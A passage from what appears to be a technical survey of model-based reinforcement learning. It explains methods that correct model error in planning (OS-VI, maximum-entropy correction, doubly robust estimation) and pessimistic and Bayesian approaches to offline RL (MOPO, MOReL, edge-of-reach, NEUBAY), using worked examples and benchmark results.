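| 1 | −5.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.71 | −6.71 |
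| 3 | −16.0 | 11.0 |

Each round reverses the error and makes it about 2.6 times as large. By the third round, both values are outside the range these rewards allow, −10 to 5. The correction has the right sign but is far too strong. In the real system, an extra reward in one state changes the difference between the two values only once, because the next state is random. In the model, the system stays in the same state for a long time and collects the extra reward repeatedly, so the difference changes by 3.6 times as much.

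If we swap the two matrices, so that the real system tends to stay in its current state and the model stays or switches with equal probability, $\epsilon_T$ is still 0.8, but the factor is now 0.72 and OS-VI converges. In this example, overestimating how often the state changes is safer than underestimating it.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested this kind of error with a model that mixes the real transitions with staying in the same state. OS-VI clearly diverged once the weight on staying put reached roughly 0.5 to 0.6. For a fixed policy, the formula for $G$ shows that the method converges for any weight up to one half and any discount below one.

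Plain tabular planning always converges, and the model determines the value function it converges to. In OS-VI, model error determines whether the iteration converges, but whenever it does, it converges to the correct value function.

### Choosing actions and learning from samples

To find a good policy, OS-VI adjusts the reward of every action and then solves the whole control problem in the model. The true optimal values are again a fixed point, because at those values each action's adjusted target equals its true target. The guarantee has the same form as before, but $\gamma'$ now depends on the worst model error over all the policies the algorithm goes through. With a perfect model, a single round gives the optimal policy.

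An agent that learns from experience can't query the average next value and sees only one next state at a time. OS-Dyna therefore learns the adjusted reward from samples. After a real transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, it makes the update

$$\bar r(s,a) \leftarrow \bar r(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - \gamma\sum_{y}\hat P(y \mid s,a)\,V(y) - \bar r(s,a)\Big]$$

and solves the model again. For a fixed policy, this has a simple interpretation. The current values already satisfy $V(s) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_y \hat P(y \mid s,a)V(y)$, so the bracket is just $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, the error that drives temporal-difference learning. OS-Dyna uses it to change the state's adjusted reward instead of its value, and solving the model passes the change on to every state that leads there.

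OS-Dyna is also more stable than OS-VI because its step size applies only part of each correction. In the coin-flip example, it converges if the step size is small enough. But if the real process moves clockwise round a ring of five states, the model moves anticlockwise, and the discount is 0.9, some errors grow at every step size. Rakhsha and colleagues' theorems cover OS-VI, and their support for OS-Dyna is experimental.

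The experiments tested OS-VI and OS-Dyna in a 6-by-6 grid with holes to avoid, where one move in ten goes in a wrong direction. The model was degraded by mixing its predictions with equal probabilities for all possible next states, which exaggerates the risk of falling into a hole. OS-VI needed fewer rounds than value iteration at every level of error in the main comparison. OS-Dyna reached the best policy much faster than Q-learning, while Dyna never found it with the degraded models. The conditions were favourable because the agent received transitions from states and actions drawn uniformly at random, and it solved the model exactly after each one.

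*Deflated Dynamics Value Iteration* (Lee, Rakhsha and colleagues, 2024) uses a different splitting. It replaces $\hat P$ in the OS-VI formula with a matrix that contains only the leading eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the transition matrix, which are the parts that make value iteration slow. Every transition matrix has the eigenvalue 1, with a constant vector as its eigenvector, so a planner can remove this part without a model. In the two-state chain, the next eigenvalue is 0.8, so the convergence factor improves from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. But when the planner is choosing actions, this simplest version gives the same sequence of policies as value iteration, because adding a constant to all values doesn't change which action is best.

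Removing further eigenvectors requires an estimate of the dynamics. The sampled version computes these eigenvectors from a learned model and its targets from real transitions. Lee and colleagues prove that this version converges to the true values with probability one if the eigenvectors and eigenvalues are correct. In two small environments where the model could not represent the true dynamics, it outperformed temporal-difference learning once it removed enough eigenvectors. Model error distorted Dyna's values in these environments but did not distort the sampled version's values in the same way.

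### Adjusting the probabilities instead

OS-VI can produce impossible values because nothing limits the adjusted reward. Rakhsha, Kemertas and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the reward alone and correct the transition probabilities. The planner chooses a few functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ of the state and queries the real system for their average next values in every state and for every action. Whenever it needs the model's distribution over next states, it uses the distribution closest to it, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, that has the right averages. The solution is a reweighting of the model's probabilities,

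$$\bar P(s' \mid s,a) \;\propto\; \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d \lambda_i\,\phi_i(s')\Big),$$

where the $d$ numbers $\lambda_i$ depend on the state and action. The planner can compute them only when it needs them, so it never has to build a complete corrected model.

In the example of the machine with the indicator lamp, Model B predicts "running, lamp on", "running, lamp off" and "broken" with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the planner uses this model's own values, 10.71 for running and 8.57 for broken, as its only function $\phi$, the real average of $\phi$ after a fast hour is 10.18. The model can match this average only with a breakdown probability of 0.25, so the corrected probabilities are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. They are still wrong about the lamp, but planning with them gives the correct value of 12.5 for running.

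This works because the true values are a rescaled version of $\phi$ plus a constant. In general, if $\epsilon$ is the square root of the model's largest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, exact queries guarantee that

$$|\bar V(s) - V(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\epsilon\;\min_w \max_{s'}\Big|V(s') - \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s')\Big|.$$

A poor model is therefore harmless if some weighted sum of the functions equals the true values. If the functions are useless, setting all weights to zero gives the usual bound for the uncorrected model, so the correction never weakens the guarantee. It also never increases the model's divergence from the truth, and in the lamp example it reduces it from 0.17 to 0.04.

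The true values are unknown in advance, so the iterated version, MoCoVI, uses its most recent value functions as $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$. Each round adds one function and one set of queries, the same number of queries as a sweep of value iteration. If the model is accurate enough, the error shrinks by a fixed factor each round, and the rate improves when past value functions combine into a good approximation of the true one. With a poor model, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but the corrected probabilities still form valid distributions, so the values stay within the possible range, which they did not with OS-VI.

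Reweighting can't add an outcome that has zero probability under the model. If a deterministic model leaves out breakdowns of the fast machine, no choice of $\lambda_i$ will introduce them. OS-VI handles this case well, with values for the running state of 15, 12, 12.6 and 12.48 in the first four rounds.

When the queried averages are noisy, the planner shouldn't match them exactly. Rakhsha and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty for deviating from the averages, which is weaker when the queries are less accurate relative to the model. Their sampled algorithm, MoCoDyna, estimates the averages from real transitions and corrects the model only with older functions, because it has too few samples for the newest ones. In the same 6-by-6 grid, MoCoVI came close to the true values within a few rounds even with the most degraded model. MoCoDyna with two or three functions clearly outperformed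 OS-Dyna and Q-learning.

### The model as a baseline

Statisticians use a related idea to estimate a new policy's performance from data collected by another policy. Importance sampling multiplies each observed return by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking the observed actions to the old policy's. The resulting estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Evaluating the new policy in a learned model is much less noisy but introduces an error of unknown size.

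Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two. Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the model's value for an action, $\hat V(s)$ its average under the new policy, and $\rho_t$ the probability ratio for the action at step $t$. Their estimate works backwards from the end of a recorded trajectory:

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big].$$

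The average of $\rho_t\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ over the old policy's actions equals $\hat V(s_t)$, so the model's contribution cancels on average and the model affects only the noise.

Suppose an operator chose fast or slow by a coin flip, and the new policy is "always fast". The ratio is 2 for a fast hour and 0 for a slow one. To keep the example to a single hour, assume the values of the next states are known. A fast hour is worth 13 if the machine keeps working and 11 if it breaks, or 12.5 on average.

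| Model's value for fast | Estimate if it survives, breaks, or ran slow | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain importance sampling) | 26, 22, 0 | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| 20 (far too high) | 6, 2, 20 | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| 12 (breakdown probability 0.5) | 14, 10, 12 | 12.5 | 1.3 |
| 12.5 (correct) | 13.5, 9.5, 12.5 | 12.5 | 1.2 |

Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 15,800 recorded hours with plain importance sampling, 175 with the wrong model and 150 with the correct one. Improving the model further wouldn't help, because the remaining noise comes from the breakdowns themselves. Jiang and Li prove that when nothing is known about how different histories lead to the same state, no unbiased method has a lower variance than theirs with perfect model values, so this noise is unavoidable.

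Long tasks are still difficult. If the old policy flips a coin every hour, about one 20-hour record in a million contains only fast hours, and the ratios in that record multiply to about a million. The model reduces the noise that these ratios amplify but does not change the ratios.

The method is called "doubly robust" because, when the old policy's probabilities also have to be estimated, the estimate is right given enough data if either those probabilities or the model's values are right. Jiang and Li assume the probabilities are known and fit the model on separate data, since reusing the same trajectories could reintroduce bias. In Mountain Car, their method was more accurate than importance sampling, even though importance sampling used all the data. In a sailing task, a weighted form of importance sampling did equally well in two of four settings.

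Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, train a policy using a simulator that takes little compute in the same way. Policy-gradient methods run the current policy and estimate which change in its parameters would increase the return. Liu and colleagues make this estimate from a few real trajectories. They then simulate trajectories that start in the same states and make closely related action choices, along with many independent ones. The difference between the two simulated averages is zero in expectation but correlated with the sampling error in the real estimate, so they subtract a multiple of it from that estimate to reduce the error.

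The simulator therefore doesn't bias the estimate, however wrong its dynamics are. Under standard assumptions, the policy converges to a local optimum of the real environment, and converges faster if real and simulated results are correlated. The correlation can be negative, because the method can subtract a negative multiple of the simulated term. The simulator also helped in a test where its reward was the negative of the real reward.

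On simulated robots, with 20 runs per setting, this was the only method tested that consistently beat training on scarce real data alone when the simulator was mildly to moderately wrong. When the simulated data were harmful, it lost the least performance. Some other methods sometimes scored higher because they relied more on the simulator, but they also failed much more severely. The method requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

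### What the corrections need from real data

All of these methods need real data from the right states and actions. Suppose an agent corrects the poor model of the two-state chain but has real transitions only from state 1. The iteration converges to −7.07 and −3.80, but the true values are −5.18 and 0.18. The largest error rises from 2.58 without the correction to 3.98 with it, because the correction removes one of two errors that had largely cancelled. Doubly robust estimation has a similar requirement, because its ratios cannot correct for actions that the old policy never took.

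The correction also adds noise. With the close model, the reward needs an adjustment of only 0.24, but the target from a single real transition has a standard deviation of 1.45. The standard error falls to the size of the adjustment only after about 36 transitions from a state. With fewer transitions, the uncorrected model may well be more accurate.

On a fixed batch of data, OS-Dyna's average update is zero when the values solve the Bellman equation of the batch's count table. Replay converges to the same values, so in the tabular case the learned model can make the calculation faster but not more accurate. The penalty in maximum-entropy correction reduces noise but keeps some of the model's bias. Jiang and Li propose a similar compromise, which treats the model's transitions as correct and subtracts its prediction for the observed next state. Its bias is at most proportional to $\epsilon_T$.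 This version was the most accurate in every setting of a test based on donation records, where the transition model was nearly perfect.

When there are too many states for a table of corrections, the agent has to learn the corrections with a function approximator, which adds its own error in every round. The experiments with OS-Dyna, MoCoDyna and the eigenvector method all used tables on small problems, so they don't show how well these corrections work with neural networks.

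## Planning from a fixed dataset

An agent that keeps acting can correct a model that overrates an action by trying the action and observing the result. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't do this because it must choose its policy using only a fixed set of recorded transitions. Hospitals and self-driving car developers have large datasets of this kind and good reasons not to experiment with half-trained policies.

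Suppose the machine has a third setting, turbo, which the operator has never used. Turbo earns 3.6 per hour but always breaks the machine, so the true value of "always turbo" is 10. The records cover slow and fast so well that the model is exact for both. For turbo the model has to extrapolate. It predicts the reward correctly but gives turbo the same breakdown probability as fast, 0.25. Planning then values "always turbo" at 15, against 12.5 for "always fast" and 12 for "always slow", so the planner picks the worst of the three policies.

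Planning also selects for errors like this one. Suppose each untested setting has a true value of 10, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. A single untested setting then has an 11 per cent chance of looking better than fast. With twenty untested settings, the chance that at least one looks better is 89 per cent, and one is enough to make the planner choose wrongly. Researchers call this model exploitation.

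### Coverage

Coverage measures how far the data contain what a policy would do. Let $\beta(s,a)$ be the share of the data with action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ would spend on that pair in the real environment. A standard coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\beta(s,a)}.$$

If $C(\pi)$ is finite, a small error on the data guarantees a small error in the policy's value. The second form of the error identity expresses the value error as a sum of one-step errors over the policy's visits in the real environment. Replacing $d^\pi$ with $C(\pi)\,\beta$ in that sum shows that the value error is at most $C(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$ times the average one-step error on the data.

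Under "always fast", a machine that starts out running spends 83 per cent of its discounted time running fast. If the operator ran it fast in only five per cent of the recorded hours, the coefficient is about 17, so the guarantee is 17 times weaker than with perfectly matched data. For "always turbo" the coefficient is infinite, so accuracy on the records does not bound the error, however high that accuracy is.

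### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Optimism about untried actions, as in R-MAX, usually helps an agent that can collect data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the same optimism is harmful offline, where it leads the agent to confidently choose actions with little support in the dataset. Pessimistic methods instead subtract a penalty from the estimated value of uncertain actions. Online, this would keep the agent from ever testing those actions, but that drawback doesn't matter offline because the agent can't test them anyway.

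MOPO applies this idea to MBPO, the method that trains a policy on short model rollouts from stored states. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from the first form of the error identity, which sums one-step errors over the states that the policy visits in the model. If the true values were available, the planner could subtract each one-step error from the reward and get the true return. They aren't, so MOPO subtracts an upper bound on the error instead:

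$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. If, for every state and action, $u(s,a)$ is at least the summed absolute difference between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones, then every policy's return in the penalised model is no higher than its true return.

The true return of the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ is at least its penalised return, which is at least the penalised return of any other policy $\pi$, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the penalised model. The penalised return of $\pi$ is below its true return by at most $2\lambda$ times the discounted sum of $u$ along its model rollouts. The factor is 2 because the penalty and the model's error each contribute up to $\lambda$ times that sum. So $\hat\pi$ can't be much worse than the policy that collected the data,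 since $u$ should be small along that policy's rollouts.

In the machine example, shifting the rewards to lie between −1.8 and 1.8 gives $\lambda = 7.2$. The model's error for turbo is 1.5, so the penalty is 10.8. This lowers turbo's value, in the original units, from 15 to −30, and the planner picks fast. Turbo's true value is 10, so the bound is valid but very loose. Because it is so loose, even a poor estimate $u$ of the error can work. Any $u$ above 0.083 makes the planner prefer fast to turbo, and any $u$ of at least 0.167 keeps the lower bound for turbo valid.

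But nobody can compute a valid $u$ for a neural network, so Yu and colleagues train several networks, each predicting a mean and a standard deviation, and use the largest predicted standard deviation as $u$. They acknowledge that this has no guarantee, and they treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. Using this $u$ also penalises outcomes that are random but well understood, such as the fast machine's breakdowns.

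MOPO's penalty mattered most when the task differed from the recorded behaviour. In one test, the records showed a simulated ant running straight ahead, and the task was to make it run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, better than the best recorded episode at 2,312, while MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 14.

### An absorbing state for the unknown

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a hard line instead. Their method has four steps:

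1. Learn a model from the data.
2. Label a state-action pair "known" if the model provably misplaces at most a share $\alpha$ of the probability there, and "unknown" otherwise.
3. Send every unknown pair to an extra state, HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step.
4. Plan in the resulting model.

With $\kappa = 3.6$, choosing turbo earns 3.6 once and then loses 3.6 every hour forever, for a value of −10.8. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, $\kappa$ equals $R_{\max}$ and the starting states are known, every policy satisfies

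$$\text{true return} \;\ge\; \text{return in the pessimistic model} \;-\; \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha.$$

The last term comes from the simulation lemma, but it now depends only on errors in the known region. The loss from pessimism depends on how soon the best policy would leave that region. With enough data and exact planning, the loss is at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the expected value of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the time of the first unknown step. At a discount of 0.99, this bound is 181 times the largest reward if the best policy leaves after 10 steps, but 1.3 times if it leaves after 500. Kidambi and colleagues construct cases in which no offline method can improve on their worst-case guarantee by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

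The guarantee again requires a detector that always labels state-action pairs correctly as known or unknown, but the practical version uses a heuristic. It trains four networks and labels a pair unknown if any two of them predict next states that are too far apart. If all four networks make the same mistake about turbo, the heuristic wrongly labels it as known.

In the MOReL experiments, a planner without safeguards exploited errors in the model. It did about as well as earlier offline methods at first, but in three of four simulated-robot tasks its real performance often fell after a few hundred policy updates. With the HALT state, learning was stable, and the policy's return in the pessimistic model never rose much above its real return. On the 12 datasets tested from D4RL, a standard benchmark where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6.

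Later methods differ mostly in how they detect uncertainty and how they respond to it. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a construction like MOReL's, but unreliable state-action pairs end the task with a reward of zero instead of a large penalty. Zero is pessimistic only if the agent could otherwise have expected a positive return. In a task where every step has a negative reward, the agent would have an incentive to choose unreliable pairs to end the task early.

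### Failure with the true dynamics

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether model error was the whole problem by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving everything else the same. It compared MOBILE, a successor of MOPO and the strongest such method at the time, with its own method, RAVL. The table shows D4RL scores over six runs. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" data from the replay buffer of that policy's training, and "medium-expert" data combine partly trained and expert behaviour.

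| Task and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
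| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE collapsed on five of the nine datasets when the true dynamics replaced its learned model. The swap also reduced the penalty to zero, because there was no model uncertainty left to penalize, and this made MOBILE the same algorithm as MOPO or any other method of this type. The experiment therefore shows that short rollouts with no pessimism can fail without any model error, and that the penalties had been preventing this failure. It doesn't show that accuracy is harmful.

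Sims and colleagues attribute the failure to states that appear only at the end of rollouts. Suppose the data contain positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, the agent moves at most one position per step, and rollouts last five steps. Position 15 can then appear only as the last state of a rollout. Its value enters the target for position 14, but no update ever starts from position 15, so nothing corrects its value. They call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at the final step but no policy can reach it earlier. This is an extreme case of the mismatched sampling that makes shared weights diverge. The policy adds to the problem by heading for whichever of these states has the most overestimated value.

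Two pieces of evidence support this explanation. First, errors in predicted rewards could have produced the exploding values seen on D4RL only if the model had predicted rewards of around $10^8$, but the sampled rewards stayed below 10. Second, the problem also appeared with exact dynamics in a small test environment, where each action moves the agent across a plane. With rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30, performance improved at first, then collapsed as the agent headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Supplying correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4 per cent of the states sampled, fixed the problem completely.

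RAVL applies pessimism to the values instead of the model, by training several value networks and using their lowest estimate in each target. The networks agree on states they have all trained on but disagree at the edge of reach, so the minimum lowers values mainly there. A model-free method that takes the same minimum penalises every action that differs from the recorded behaviour. RAVL is less restrictive because its rollouts already contain the current policy's actions. With learned models, its average score over 12 datasets was 77.3, slightly below MOBILE's 80.0, but it also worked with the true dynamics.

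Sims and colleagues say that existing uncertainty penalties work on D4RL mainly by accident, because uncertainty tends to be high at edge-of-reach states. This explanation fits MOPO and its successors, which use very short rollouts. It fits MOReL less well, because it plans up to 500 steps ahead and its HALT state has a fixed low value. Sims and colleagues also note that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, so model error may matter much more elsewhere.

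### Long rollouts and an average over models

Longer rollouts also reduce the influence of untrained values because they give the final value less weight. At a discount factor of 0.99, that weight is 0.53 after 64 steps and 0.006 after 512. However, model errors can compound over longer rollouts. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes this trade-off between bootstrapping bias and model error in offline planning.

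Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use long rollouts and drop the penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, looks for the policy with the best average return over all plausible models, whereas a strictly pessimistic method looks for the one with the best return in the worst model that fits the data. NEUBAY's policy can also base its actions on what has happened so far in the episode.

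Suppose the data leave two equally plausible models of turbo, with breakdown probabilities of 0.25 and 1. "Always turbo" is worth 15 in the first model and 10 in the second. Its average of 12.5 is no better than "always fast". But a policy with memory can run turbo until the first breakdown and always use fast afterwards. This policy is worth 14 in the first model and 11.6 in the second, an average of 12.8. A pessimistic planner chooses "always fast" instead, which is worth 12.5 in both models. If turbo always breaks the machine, the policy with memory earns 0.9 less than "always fast".

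Ni and colleagues demonstrate this with two slot machines. The data cover only one of them, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays that one. An agent like NEUBAY's briefly tries the other and stays with it if it pays better, so it loses a little when the untested machine is worse and gains a lot when it is better. They also prove that on some datasets the averaging policy does better in the real environment than the worst-case policy. Their argument uses a weaker notion of coverage that averages over models, so a single plausible model that is wrong outside the data no longer makes the coverage coefficient infinite.

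For larger tasks, NEUBAY works as follows:

1. It trains 100 networks on the data and treats them as equally likely models.
2. For each rollout it draws one network and keeps it throughout, whereas MBPO draws a new one at every step. The rollout starts from a recorded state, together with the history that led there.
3. The rollout has no fixed length. It stops when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset, or when the episode ends.
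4. A policy and a value function with memory train on a mixture of real and predicted data.

Layer normalisation keeps predicted states from growing exponentially over the long rollouts. Inside each network, it rescales the vector of $k$ hidden features to a fixed length of $\sqrt{k}$. The network then sets negative features to zero and multiplies the result by the output weights $W$ to predict the change in the state, so the size of this change is at most $\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W\rVert$. After $H$ steps, the average predicted state is at most $H\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W\rVert$ from the start, a bound that grows linearly with $H$. Predictions can still be wrong within that distance. On one Halfcheetah dataset, the size of predicted states diverged after about 10 steps without normalisation and stayed bounded with it.

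In 21 of 23 1,000-step tasks, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. Performance depended heavily on these lengths. The next table shows how the average score on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets changed when rollouts stopped at lower levels of disagreement.

| Rollouts stop when disagreement exceeds | Average score |
|---|---|
| the highest level in the data | 80.1 |
| the 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
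| the 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| the 90th percentile | 22.5 |

The low scores came with severely overestimated values, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts. Janner and colleagues found the reverse with MBPO, where 200-step rollouts did worse than short ones. But MBPO used fixed rollout lengths and could correct its values with new real data.

### Where NEUBAY wins and loses

NEUBAY had the best mean score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. On average it trailed the best pessimistic methods, scoring 80.1 against 83.6 on D4RL locomotion and 64.7 against 73.3 on NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data. Its results depended on coverage. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets. On medium-quality datasets, it was among the best on 5 of 7 with moderate coverage but only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. In AntMaze, where a simulated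 ant navigates a maze, it averaged 28.8 against 64.9 for the best model-based method.

Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY gives the cleanest comparison because nothing else changes. A small penalty made almost no difference to the D4RL locomotion average (79.8 or 80.4, depending on its size), while the largest reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets. On Hopper with medium data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY scored above zero, even the smallest penalty lowered the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

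It is less clear whether adapting during the episode explains the results. Without memory, NEUBAY's average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and collapsed in AntMaze, but it rose slightly on NeoRL, from 64.7 to 66.8. On the locomotion tasks, rollout length affected performance far more than memory did.

### Pessimism under other names

A method that drops the penalty can still constrain the policy in other ways. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, describe their method, PSPO, as free of pessimism. PSPO samples models, with more weight on those whose value targets agree with the current value estimates, but it also penalises the policy for departing from the behaviour in the data. Removing this penalty lowered scores by between 5 and 79 per cent, depending on the dataset.

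PSPO averaged 91.2 on 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The reported p-value of 0.029 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Its models' predicted returns are consistently higher than the real ones, so unlike MOReL's, they can't serve as a lower bound on real returns. The weighting is also somewhat circular, since a model gains weight by supporting an inflated value estimate. On the Halfcheetah datasets examined, the weights were so uneven that the ten models were effectively only one or two.

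Lin and colleagues prove that the values, policy and model weights converge together if the models are similar enough. With rewards of at most 1, a discount of 0.99 and the weighting strength used in the experiments, the next-state probabilities of any two models must differ by less than about 0.0000003 in total. No realistic set of learned models meets this condition, so the theorem doesn't explain the method's stability. Even if the condition were met, the final policy would be optimal only for the weighted models and the penalised objective, not for the real environment.

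Methods that penalize uncertainty can also use long rollouts. Ni and colleagues discuss ADM-v2, another 2026 method, which runs its model for whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and does well with an uncertainty penalty. Its longest rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could hurt when it was weak. Since learned models can usefully run for hundreds of steps with or without a penalty, the remaining dispute is about what to do where the models disagree. MOPO lowers the reward there, while NEUBAY stops the rollout and trusts the value estimate. Both approaches depend on the models disagreeing where they are wrong.

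The benchmarks can't settle this, partly because the comparisons aren't fully offline. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the real environment. They describe this as common practice, and the competing methods did the same. Someone with only a fixed dataset could not have chosen the penalty needed on Hopper or known to omit it on AntMaze. The choice also depends on how much harm a failed trial would do. An operator who can repair the machine in an hour may want to test turbo, but Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty for safety-critical uses.
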